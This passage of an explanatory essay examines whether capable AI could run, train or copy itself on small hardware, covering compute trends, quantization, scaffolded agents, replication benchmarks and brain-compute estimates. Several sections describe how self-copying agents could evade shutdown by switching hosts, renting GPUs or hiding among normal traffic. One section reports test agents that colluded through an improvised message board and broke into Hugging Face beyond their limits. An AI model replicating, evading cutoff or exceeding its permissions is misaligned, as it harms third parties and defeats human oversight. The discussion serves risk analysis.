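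A later experiment supports the finding that progress is slow at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han combined model designs and training text from different years between 2019 and 2025. They trained each combination with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the gaming card from the section on self-improvement could do in about a day and a half, and scored the models on fairly easy tests. Newer text made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together they made it about 15 times more efficient over six years, or 1.57 times a year.

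That is half the usual estimate of threefold a year, but the experiment left out some sources of progress, such as artificially generated training data. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models more than large ones, because a small model has little capacity to waste. If so, an AI on modest hardware could still make useful progress on data.

Gains that depend on scale also make past progress a poor guide to future progress. Suppose a company discovers nothing new and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, but with more computation each time. Its training efficiency would appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but would stay at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

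An AI that searches for a better design on one gaming card could also discover a good one and reject it. A design that would greatly outperform the transformer at data-centre scale might look only slightly better, or even worse, in the experiments that the card can run.

### The limits of quantization

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of values. A simple version takes a group of weights, divides their range into equal steps, and stores the number of the nearest step for each weight, plus a scaling factor for the group. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, 4 bits give 16 values about 0.13 apart, and no weight changes by more than 0.07. With 2 bits, there are four values, 0.67 apart, and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.33. One unusually large weight widens the steps for its whole group, which is why the groups are usually small.

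Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts both the memory needed and the reading time to a quarter. By the densing law, developers would need seven months to get the same reduction from better models. But quantization can't continue at that pace, because only two more halvings remain before each weight has a single bit, and they do more damage than the first two, as Unsloth's tests of Mistral Large 4 showed.

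The file's size also limits how much information it can hold. If a model has learned 2 bits of facts per parameter, no rounding method can keep them all in a file with 1 bit per parameter. Simple rounding fails well before that limit, as rounding to 4 bits did in the experiments with invented biographies. Training at low precision from the start usually works better because the model can adjust to the coarse values.

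This limit probably tightens as developers train small models for longer, because each weight then holds more information that rounding could destroy. A forecast that assumes both the full rate of the densing law and ever fewer bits per weight would therefore count some of the savings twice.

### How far does a gaming card trail the frontier?

The most direct evidence comes from comparing the best models that run on one gaming card with the best models of any size. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that an RTX 5090 could run models that matched the best results of 6 to 12 months earlier. The analysis, preserved on Longterm Wiki, used four measures, including science questions and user ratings. It assumed the card could run models with up to about 40 billion parameters. An earlier Epoch analysis found that open-weight models of any size trailed the frontier by 5 to 22 months.

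Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lag of 6 to 12 months corresponds to 7 to 14 points. For comparison, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini (September 2024) and o3 (April 2025) are about 10 points apart.

Epoch warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The lag for models that fit on one card also overlaps with the lag measured without that limit, which is another reason to suspect that the tests are incomplete. If they measured everything that large models do better, the limit should have added noticeably to the delay.

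The densing law allows a rough prediction of when a trillion-parameter model's ability will fit on smaller machines. Going from a trillion parameters to 30 billion takes five halvings, because 2⁵ = 32. At 3.5 months each, that is about 18 months. The table also shows the result if progress were half as fast:

| Machine | Parameters that fit comfortably at 4 bits | Halvings from 1 trillion | Time at 3.5 months each | Time at 7 months each |
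|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation card, 96 GB | 150 billion | 2.7 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Gaming card, 32 GB | 30 billion | 5.1 | 18 months | 35 months |
| Phone | 8 billion | 7.0 | 24 months | 49 months |

At the faster rate, a 30-billion-parameter model would match Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, by about April 2028.

The observed lag of 6 to 12 months is shorter than the predicted 18. Under the densing law, the number of parameters needed falls by a factor of 3.3 to 11 over that time, so a 40-billion-parameter model should match an older one with 130 to 430 billion. The leading models of 2024 may have been about that size, but their developers haven't said. Optimising small models for the tests would also shorten the apparent lag.

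Mixture-of-experts models complicate the comparison further, because a trillion-parameter model that uses 52 billion parameters per token is probably less capable than a dense model with a trillion. A rule of thumb estimates the equivalent dense size as the geometric mean of the two numbers, which gives about 230 billion for Large 4. Getting from there to 30 billion takes three halvings, or about ten months, which does fall within the observed range. But the rule has little evidence behind it, and Li's results suggest that it fails for factual knowledge.

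The prediction therefore seems reasonable for tests of mathematics, programming and similar skills, but too optimistic for knowledge. A 30-billion-parameter model from any year can hold only about 3% as many facts as a trillion-parameter model.

The densing law also can't continue indefinitely. If the number of parameters needed for a given ability kept halving every 3.5 months, then in less than seven years the ability of a trillion-parameter model would fit in the 64 kilobytes of a Commodore 64, which could hold about 130,000 weights at 4 bits each.

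### Why the frontier stays expensive

An ability gets cheaper to reproduce after someone has reached it, but developers use most of the savings to build stronger models. According to *From AGI to ASI*, investment in AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade, and the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year. A company that finds a method twice as efficient can halve its costs or train a better model for the same money, and the leading companies have generally chosen the better model.

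The estimates of yearly progress show how long a small machine might need to catch up with one fixed target. By the earlier figures, finishing a 2025 frontier run in 100 days would take methods about 18,000 times more efficient on eight H100 GPUs, or 700,000 times on a gaming card. Without any improvement in the hardware, the wait would be:

| Yearly fall in training computation | Eight H100 GPUs | One gaming card |
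|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times (small experiments) | 22 years | 30 years |
| 3 times | 9 years | 12 years |
| 6 times | 5.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 16 times | 3.5 years | 5 years |
| 60 times | 2.4 years | 3.3 years |

These times don't account for memory limits. The bottom two rows use Scher's catch-up rates, which depend partly on help from stronger models and on discoveries made with large computers. An isolated AI on one machine would have neither, so the top row is probably closer to what it could achieve. If it could read new research and download new open-weight models, it would benefit from work done on much larger machines and could progress much faster.

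The largest models would also improve in the meantime. If efficiency improved sixfold a year and the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, the eight-GPU server could match the 2025 model in 2031. By then, the largest runs would use better methods and about 2,000 times more computation than in 2025.

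## Small programs that use a large model running elsewhere

An AI agent can use a frontier model from a machine too small to run one. The agent's scaffold, the program around the model, can run on almost any computer and send text over the Internet to a model in a data centre, which returns the next command. Copying such an agent means copying only a few small files, because the large model stays with a company that charges for its use.

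### An agent in 50 kilobytes

OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that became popular in early 2026, works this way. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, text files in the agent's workspace define how it behaves. One file describes its personality, values and style, and the agent reads it at the start of every session.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 LessWrong post by eggsyntax, estimates that the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes. They would fit in the memory of a Commodore 64. OpenClaw itself has about 8,000 files and 4.7 million words, or roughly 30 megabytes at six characters per word. But anyone can download it, so an agent that moves to another computer doesn't have to bring it along.

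To copy itself, the agent needs a server where it can install OpenClaw and upload its files. eggsyntax thinks current models can easily manage the technical part. Over a slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, even a megabyte of files takes less than a second, while the 605-gigabyte 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 would take more than five days.

The table compares this arrangement with a compact seed AI and with a model on its own server:

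| | Compact seed AI | Mistral Large 4 on its own server | Scaffold with a remote model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | Perhaps 64 KB | A few hundred lines, plus software libraries | About 50 KB of its own text, plus a public program of some 30 MB |
| Running footprint | One ordinary computer | 630 GB of memory | One ordinary computer, plus part of a provider's data centre |
| Building cost | Thought and cheap experiments | Training on 3,800 chips | Almost nothing for the agent, because the developer has already trained the model |

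The scaffold is small like the old seed only on the machine where it runs. Its total footprint is as large as that of any other agent using the same model, and somebody still had to pay for training. The agent can improve its own instructions and code, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, but it can't train the remote model's weights unless the provider sells that service. Its largest gains come from switching to a better model when a developer releases one. This requires no research by the agent, but the agent can't control when it happens.

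### What it costs to keep running

At Mistral's prices, the 100-step task from the section on running costs came to about 90 cents. An agent completing two such tasks an hour, day and night, would spend about $43 a day. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for a single A100 data-centre GPU at $1–2 an hour, or $24–48 a day. For about the same money, the agent can rent one GPU to run a small model or buy answers from a trillion-parameter model. An agent that buys answers pays only when it needs them, so an idle copy costs almost nothing.

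Copying the files is practically free, but running a thousand copies nonstop would cost $43,000 a day, so the number of active copies depends on income. eggsyntax describes agents that try to earn money through prediction markets, small freelance jobs and new cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these attempts fail, and real successes are hard to tell from hype. Agents can work for less than people, but copies with the same skills would compete for the same work, so the thousandth would probably earn less than the first.

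### Who can cut the agent off?

An agent of this kind needs a server, a way to pay and access to a model. A hosting company can stop it by shutting down the server, a bank by blocking its card, and a model provider by refusing its requests. Researchers might also find a security flaw in the scaffold that lets them disable many agents at once.

But someone has to notice the agent first, and eggsyntax points out that it looks like any other web application that sends requests to a language model. In the discussion below the post, he adds that providers together process tens of trillions of tokens a day, which makes a few agents hard to find. An agent that does two 100-step tasks an hour processes nearly 500 million tokens a day, mostly earlier text read from the cache. A hundred such agents would be a tiny share of the total, but ten thousand would be easier to notice because they would process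 about 5 trillion tokens a day.

Commenters raised several practical objections. One who ran an OpenClaw agent said it was very passive and often asked permission before acting. He also said the best models were expensive and tended to avoid doing anything harmful. Another argued that agents would have trouble opening accounts because they still struggle with the checks websites use to keep out bots. He expected many visible failures before any agent spread widely, which would give defenders time to learn. A third pointed out that cryptocurrency payments leave a public trail.

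These objections apply mainly to an agent acting alone. A person can open the accounts, supply the first money and write instructions that encourage the agent to spread. Companies also don't find every false account quickly. Anthropic has accused three laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data, which suggests that organised customers can use a model heavily before the provider stops them.

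eggsyntax compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, not to an AI takeover. In 2021, police in eight countries acted together against the Emotet malware, seizing servers and making arrests, but it was spreading again within a year. Agents could be harder to eliminate because they can look for ways around an obstacle. Their files also change as they add notes and edit their instructions, and the versions that spread best would become more common. Still, eggsyntax notes that many evolutionary lineages die out, and he put the chance of serious harm from this source in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams that people start.

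### Open-weight models with many hosts

Cutting off an agent works best when only one company controls access to the model it uses. Any company with suitable servers can offer an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall the copies others have downloaded. An agent banned by one host can send the same requests to another.

Suppose that each host has a 90% chance of detecting and blocking an agent within a month, independently of the others. With n hosts, the chance that at least one still serves it is

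1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 10% for one host, 27% for three and 88% for twenty. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If hosts share information about abusive customers or use the same payment company, one detection could block the agent almost everywhere. If some hosts never check, the agent needs to find only one of them.

An agent might also rent a server and run the open model itself. Air and colleagues give a price of $5–8 an hour for two H100 GPUs, so eight would cost $480–770 a day, which is 11 to 18 times what the single agent above spends on tokens. But by the earlier estimate, such a server can hold about nine copies of Mistral Large 4's context if the weights are compressed to 3 bits each, so nine agents could share it for $53–85 each per day. Losing access to every model provider might therefore raise costs for a group of agents by only about a quarter at the low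 rental price, and about double them at the high one. The agents would still need an account with the company that owns the GPUs.

Switching models can also make the agent less capable. In the discussion, eggsyntax argued that the first such agents would depend on a few leading commercial models, because the open models of early 2026 were poor at long tasks. This dependence would give the models' providers a strong means of control. One commenter expected open models to be good enough within six to nine months. eggsyntax expects that as open models improve, agents that copy only their text files and agents that copy whole models will merge into a single threat, since an agent that can run its own model is much harder to shut down.

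### Who supplied the hardware in replication tests?

Several groups have tested whether a model can set up a working copy of itself on another machine. The models' success rates have risen quickly, but most of the tests provide the hardware that an escaped AI would find hardest to get.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai describe their experiments as the first to test self-replication from start to finish. Air and colleagues report that one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of attempts. The model had direct access to the machine that was to receive the copy. That machine had to be fairly powerful, since 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. The Fudan group concluded that AI systems had already crossed a "red line".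 Its results show that a fairly small open model could install and start a copy of itself, but not that it could obtain a computer to run the copy on.

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced in 2025, divides replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing the model on new hardware, and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. A task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, which is a generous standard. If attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success per attempt has about a 50% chance of solving the task within ten attempts.

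RepliBench also tests the steps separately, but a model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that several of the necessary abilities were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

Models' success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute still considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The models had particular difficulty gaining and keeping access to new computing resources. AISI had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

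*SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) sets a stricter standard, which requires a copy to keep working and be able to replicate in different computing environments. They found significant obstacles in the models they tested, including difficulty retaining context and coordinating several agents.

In a May 2026 study for Palisade Research, Air and colleagues told agents to break into other machines and replicate themselves there. The researchers supplied every machine and deliberately gave the targets weak security. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

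| Model | Where it ran | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 with 80 GB | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 with 80 GB | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s with 80 GB each | 19% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Provider's machines | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Provider's machines | 81% | 72% |

In the bottom two rows, GPT-5.4 and Claude installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of copying themselves, because neither had access to its own weights. A successful run by Claude therefore puts a weaker model on the new machine, one that succeeded at the same task in only 19% of its own attempts. An agent built on a closed model can pass on its instructions this way, but not its full ability.

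In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself three times in a row across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes and ran without human help. The researchers had provided all four machines, each of which had an A100 or H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Outside the laboratory, this requirement would exclude most computers. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and the receiving machine needs enough GPU memory to run it. Air and colleagues acknowledge that few servers reachable over the Internet have suitable GPUs and think finding one that is also vulnerable would probably be the main bottleneck.

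They also argue that the two smaller successful models could replicate on consumer hardware, because an RTX 5090 can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. At 8 bits per weight, Qwen3.6-27B would take up 27 of the card's 32 gigabytes and leave little room for context. At 4 bits it would fit easily, but the compression might lower its success rate on such a long task.

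In some runs, the agent downloaded the public Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. An agent that uses an open model can therefore copy itself to a new machine as a few text files and download the model there. This makes copying easier, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed to run the model.

### Building a copy from a description

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) studies a kind of replication closer to the original seed AI. Copying a weights file produces an identical model, which leaves no variation for evolution to act on. In these experiments, a model must instead write a "genome" containing the code for its offspring's network, the code that trains it and the text it trains on. The first test is whether the offspring can write the genome in turn.

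The models have only about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, so training a new one in every generation is practical. Their size also limits how much they can pass on. Morris and colleagues measured raw memorisation at 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, 10,000 parameters can store about 4.5 kilobytes and 1.2 million about 540 kilobytes. The smallest models would therefore have to fit their whole description into a few pages of code.

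Such a system could meet all three requirements for minimal hardware: short code, a small running footprint and training that takes little compute for every successor. But in the simplest case, the offspring learns only to repeat the genome, and can't do research or use a computer for other tasks. The agents in the Palisade tests can do far more, but they need weights that someone else trained on large machines.

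### Whose computers ran the agents in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents acted outside their permitted limits, but they did not have to find or pay for the hardware that ran their models.

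OpenAI had launched the agents in its own research environment. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and used other companies' services to relay data. The models that chose the commands appear to have stayed on computers under OpenAI's control, because OpenAI was later able to shut down all work involving the main model's family, lock away the weights and stop inference.

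METR found that activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but it could not establish why so many stopped at once. OpenAI could stop the agents because it controlled the hardware, but it didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It connected the activity to the attack the next day. OpenAI reported shutting down the model family by 23 July, then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

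## Whether a human-level system could fit on one consumer chip, and whether it would come early enough

The most capable agents in the previous section depended on models in data centres. The human brain is the main reason to think that an even more capable AI could run on far less hardware. It uses about 20 watts, much less than a gaming PC, yet it can do research, manage a company or learn a new trade. Several writers have estimated how much computation a brain performs and compared the result with what an ordinary graphics card can do.

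### Counting operations in the brain

In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at that grant-making organisation, looked for an amount of computing power that would be enough for any mental task a person can do. He put most weight on a method that counts signals between neurons. A neuron sends short electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre that branches out to other neurons. The connections are called synapses, and a spike that arrives at one can make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The estimate is

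FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second. One operation per spike is enough for the simplest models, in which each spike adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's input. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, so his range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

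He also estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. An early estimate, which assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, implies between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ operations a second for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. The early estimate leaves out much of what a retina does, but the networks may use far more arithmetic than necessary.

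Carlsmith compares his project to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether a builder has enough for a new one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need fewer. He also warns that the right software may be very hard to create, however much hardware is available.

### Byrnes's case for a single card

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work on the same principles as the brain, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that one gaming PC could probably run a human-level system. The system he has in mind could invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He gives a 75% chance that a PC with an RTX 4090, the best gaming card of January 2023, could run it, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC sold in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

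These probabilities assume that people already know how to build such an AI and have spent about three years making it efficient. They don't include the chance that nobody finds the method.

Byrnes uses Carlsmith's formula with lower values. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses because the higher count seems to come from an unexplained figure in a talk and from rounding several numbers up. He uses one operation per spike because, in one theory, neurons combine their inputs through logical ANDs and ORs. This gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. An RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is close enough for an estimate this rough.

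Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound because it reflects the computation needed to imitate neurons, and a programmer who understood the brain's methods could implement them directly. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them takes vastly longer. Byrnes guesses that direct implementation might reduce the computation by a factor of 100, though he doesn't show how he arrived at that number.

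Imitating a video game console approximately can take far less computing speed than reproducing it exactly. The Super Nintendo, released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce its behaviour perfectly struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Less exact programs had played the same games well in the 1990s on 25-megahertz PCs, which had about 1/120 of that PC's clock speed. But those programmers knew how the console worked, whereas nobody yet knows which details of a brain are safe to leave out.

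Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a much higher requirement. In early 2023, the median of 108 forecasts was that an AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after it was first demonstrated. Byrnes thinks this is at least 3,000 times too high. He suspects that many forecasters assumed there would be no important new algorithms, and notes that their question set a lower bar than his, which a huge language model might pass by brute force.

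| Estimate | FLOP/s | RTX 5090 cards needed at 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 1, about 5% busy |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 1, about half busy |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 5 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | About 480 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10¹⁷ | About 1,400 |

Calling 10¹⁴ an upper bound is therefore too strong, since Carlsmith's range extends a thousand times higher. But five current gaming cards would meet his middle estimate. If arithmetic were the only requirement, running a human-level AI would be cheap under most of these assumptions.

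### Could it be smaller still?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that brains did not evolve to do science, so a system built for it might need much less computation. Programs beat the best people at chess with far less computation than an insect's brain performs. He thought it conceivable that a mind no more sophisticated than a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete people at both.

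Chess may be a poor guide to how much hardware a human-level system needs. The engineer Jacob Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that board games such as Go are so simple that a very small network can learn nearly everything useful about them, and a larger one gains little. Science involves far more facts and more varied problems.

Yudkowsky went much further than Byrnes. He once wrote that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, though perhaps with worse fine motor control. He also wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity got general intelligence to run on a home computer from 1995 after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. Both remarks concern the ultimate limits of software rather than what researchers might achieve soon.

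Byrnes found no written justification for either remark and doubts the one about the 286. Someone else had already objected that the processor is too slow to do even a few operations on every pixel of a video feed. A modest 640-by-480 video at 30 frames a second contains over 9 million pixels a second, and a 286 executed at most a few million instructions a second. It could also address only 16 megabytes of memory, about an eighth of the billion bits that Turing thought his imitation game would need. Byrnes suspects that this is too little memory to hold the knowledge needed for human-level work, and that the processor is too slow to compensate by working things out again each time it needs them.

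He leaves the 1995 computer aside because the answer would make no practical difference. If a common gaming PC is enough, the hardware is already impossible to control. But the memory objection applies to the older machine too, since a typical home computer of 1995 had no more than 16 megabytes. Its hard disk held several hundred megabytes, which a program could search, though slowly.

### The memory problem

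Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes of information. He guessed that GPT-3 would take up about 100 gigabytes after compression and contain a hundred times more knowledge of vocabulary, celebrities, insects and the like than any person has. A person's knowledge of such things would then take up about a gigabyte. He thinks this kind of knowledge fills at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. Storing 100 bits a second for 25 years gives the same total, and that rate seems high to him.

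The weakest step is the guess that GPT-3 contains a hundred times as much knowledge as a person. Nobody has measured that ratio, and the final figure is directly proportional to it.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit tenfold, to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly knew 9,000 books almost word for word. At a megabyte each, the books would take up 9 gigabytes. Good compression might reduce this to 3, but Peek also memorised telephone books, which are harder to compress, and he must have known many other things.

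The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and the RTX 5090 has 32. The original 10 gigabytes would fit on either, but 100 would need four RTX 5090s and would slightly exceed even the 96 gigabytes of the workstation card. Byrnes nevertheless kept his 75% because, he said, he had already allowed plenty of room for error. For memory, that room was small, since his example card, the RTX 4090, could hold 2.4 times the first estimate and the limit rose tenfold.

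These figures measure information, and current neural networks would need larger files to store it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, networks stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter. If each parameter takes up 8 bits, 10 gigabytes of knowledge would need a 40-gigabyte file, and 100 gigabytes would need 400. Byrnes expects a human-level system to use a different algorithm, which might store facts more compactly, but he can't point to one that does.

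The PC could leave most of this knowledge on its disk. Byrnes notes that people often fail to see a connection until someone gives them a hint, which suggests that most of a person's knowledge is idle at any moment. A disk that reads 10 gigabytes per second could replace 20 gigabytes on the card in two seconds. That would be fast enough for an AI that works on one subject for minutes at a time, but far too slow for one that needs all its knowledge for every thought. Current mixture-of-experts models wouldn't benefit much, because they switch experts from token to token.

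Running the AI also takes working memory, which Byrnes assumes is small because the cortex has only about 20 billion neurons. Even one byte per neuron would take 20 gigabytes, most of the memory on an RTX 4090. His estimate therefore works only if the program can avoid keeping separate data for every neuron.

### Cannell's objection

Cannell thinks the approach to memory is wrong. He puts the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes, a thousand times Byrnes's first estimate, and has argued that training a human-level AI would take about a thousand GPUs because of memory, not arithmetic. He thinks the brain can use so little energy partly because its circuits are large, and that compressing them would save space but require much more computation.

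A comment below Byrnes's 2023 post illustrates this trade-off between memory and computation with programs that store three-dimensional scenes. A compact neural network has to use all its parameters to compute the colour of a single point. A program that stores the scene in a large, well-organised index finds the point in a few steps, but the index takes up far more memory.

The problem is worse on graphics cards, because they reach their advertised speeds only when they multiply full grids of numbers. Each neuron in the brain connects to a tiny fraction of the others, so most of the arithmetic in a direct simulation would be multiplication by zero. Cannell estimates that the brain's 10¹⁴ operations a second correspond to about 10¹⁶ on graphics cards, or 48 RTX 5090s at their 16-bit peak. The comment puts the figure at 10¹⁷. It adds that if every operation requires a byte from memory, an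 RTX 4090 can supply only a hundredth of the 10¹⁴ bytes needed each second.

Another commenter, who works on AI chips, puts the brain's memory even higher, at 68 terabytes. This assumes 68 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and one byte per connection.

| Memory estimate | RTX 5090s (32 GB) | Blackwell Ultra GPUs (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 100 GB | 4 | 1 |
| 10 TB | 313 | 35 |
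| 68 TB | 2,125 | 237 |

Byrnes replies that if the brain used extra memory to save computation, it should need less arithmetic per thought than a compact language model. He estimates that GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process one token, including the backward pass. If a tenth of the cortex does similar work and one thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP. On these numbers GPT-3 needs a tenth as much arithmetic, so the brain's size doesn't seem to save it any.

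This comparison is weak evidence, because nobody knows whether one pass through GPT-3 is equivalent to one human thought. The same commenter who described the stored scenes uses slightly different figures and finds the two about equal. He also points out that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much text or less, which may be what its extra capacity is for.

Cannell also argues that people can do more than GPT-3, so they probably store more. Byrnes thinks the human advantage is the ability to work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, which he attributes to how people learn rather than how much they have stored.

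The AI might fit on one gaming card if Byrnes is right, but it would need about half of an NVIDIA 72-GPU rack if Cannell is right. Either system would be small by data-centre standards, and a modest company could own the hardware.

### Could one card also train it?

A seed AI would have to be trained on minimal hardware, as well as run on it once trained. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes claimed that something like one consumer gaming GPU would be enough for both, even when training a human-level AI from scratch. He expects this from a new kind of brain-like learning algorithm rather than from language models, which he doesn't think will ever reach human level.

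His main evidence is that such an algorithm exists in people's heads. He describes the cortex as a fairly uniform learning system that starts with almost no knowledge. Its design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also specifies the rest of the body. People used that one design to invent farming, science and computers, although evolution had not selected it for any of them.

A comparison in the earlier post makes it seem possible to train a human-level system with little compute. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. Byrnes contrasts this with Karnofsky's estimate that the compute used to train such a system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, a ratio about seven orders of magnitude higher.

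Karnofsky's figure exaggerates the gap. With the 38,000 copies from the section on self-improvement, the difference from the human ratio is about 2,000-fold, which is still large but far below ten million. Carl Shulman has suggested that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years, and that our ancestors died too soon to do so. Byrnes thinks this may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, because he doubts that the brain's capacity is large enough.

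Byrnes had made a weaker claim in his 2021 post *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, where he thought it plausible that training would cost less than $10 million. He was responding to Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, who multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 30 years to get 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime of learning. She assumed that a computer would typically need a thousand times more, and gave this approach 5% of the weight in her forecast.

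The table applies several versions of the estimate to a card that sustains 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and to H100s running at 40% of their peak. It leaves out memory and assumes that ten H100s can share the work perfectly.

| Basis for the estimate | Computation (FLOP) | One gaming card | Ten H100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's lifetime, without the extra factor of 1,000 | 10²⁴ | 380 years | 8 years |
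| 20 years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²² | 24 years | 6 months |
| A thousandth of GPT-4's training | 2 × 10²² | 8 years | 2 months |
| 20 years at 10¹² FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 3 months | 2 days |

A card that only just matches a brain's speed would take about as long to train an AI as parents take to raise a child. To finish in months, as Byrnes imagines, the card would need most of the hundredfold saving he guesses would come from implementing the brain's methods directly. The 2025 claim about training is therefore much more demanding than the claim about running the AI, which a card could do even without that saving.

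Byrnes expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. That is more than one consumer chip, but anyone can rent such machines, and governments would find it very hard to monitor everyone who does.

Cotra's further reason for doubt was that if training were this cheap, companies could have afforded it for years. A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* puts the current price of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a human lifetime by its estimate, at about $200,000. Byrnes answers that nobody can train a model with an undiscovered algorithm. This is a fair answer, but it means that lack of computation has not been the obstacle for some time. Thousands of researchers with enough hardware have failed to find the algorithm, which suggests that finding it is hard. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that it would take another 5 to 25 years.

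### Would larger, weaker systems come first?

Even if a human-level AI eventually fits on one card, its effect on the world will depend on what larger machines can do by then. Christiano made this argument in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", which he and Yudkowsky debated in 2021. Before a technology works very well, there is usually a version that works less well or costs more. If even that version is valuable, someone builds it. By the time an efficient version exists, people have already used and adapted to its predecessors.

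For AI, Christiano expected this to be visible in economic growth. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled within a single year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

If the first human-level AI needed 10,000 gaming cards, and better methods cut that number by a factor of three each year, it would fit on one card after a little over eight years. If the number fell by a factor of 11 each year, as the densing law suggests for current models, the wait would be under four years. By then, the original owner could run 10,000 copies on the same machines, or one much larger system. A hobbyist's AI would enter a world that already had many like it, and some far more capable.

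Measured lags are even shorter. On common tests, models that run on a gaming card reach the largest models' scores 6 to 12 months later. Christiano's argument is only about which system comes first, so it can hold even if the head start leaves very little time to prepare.

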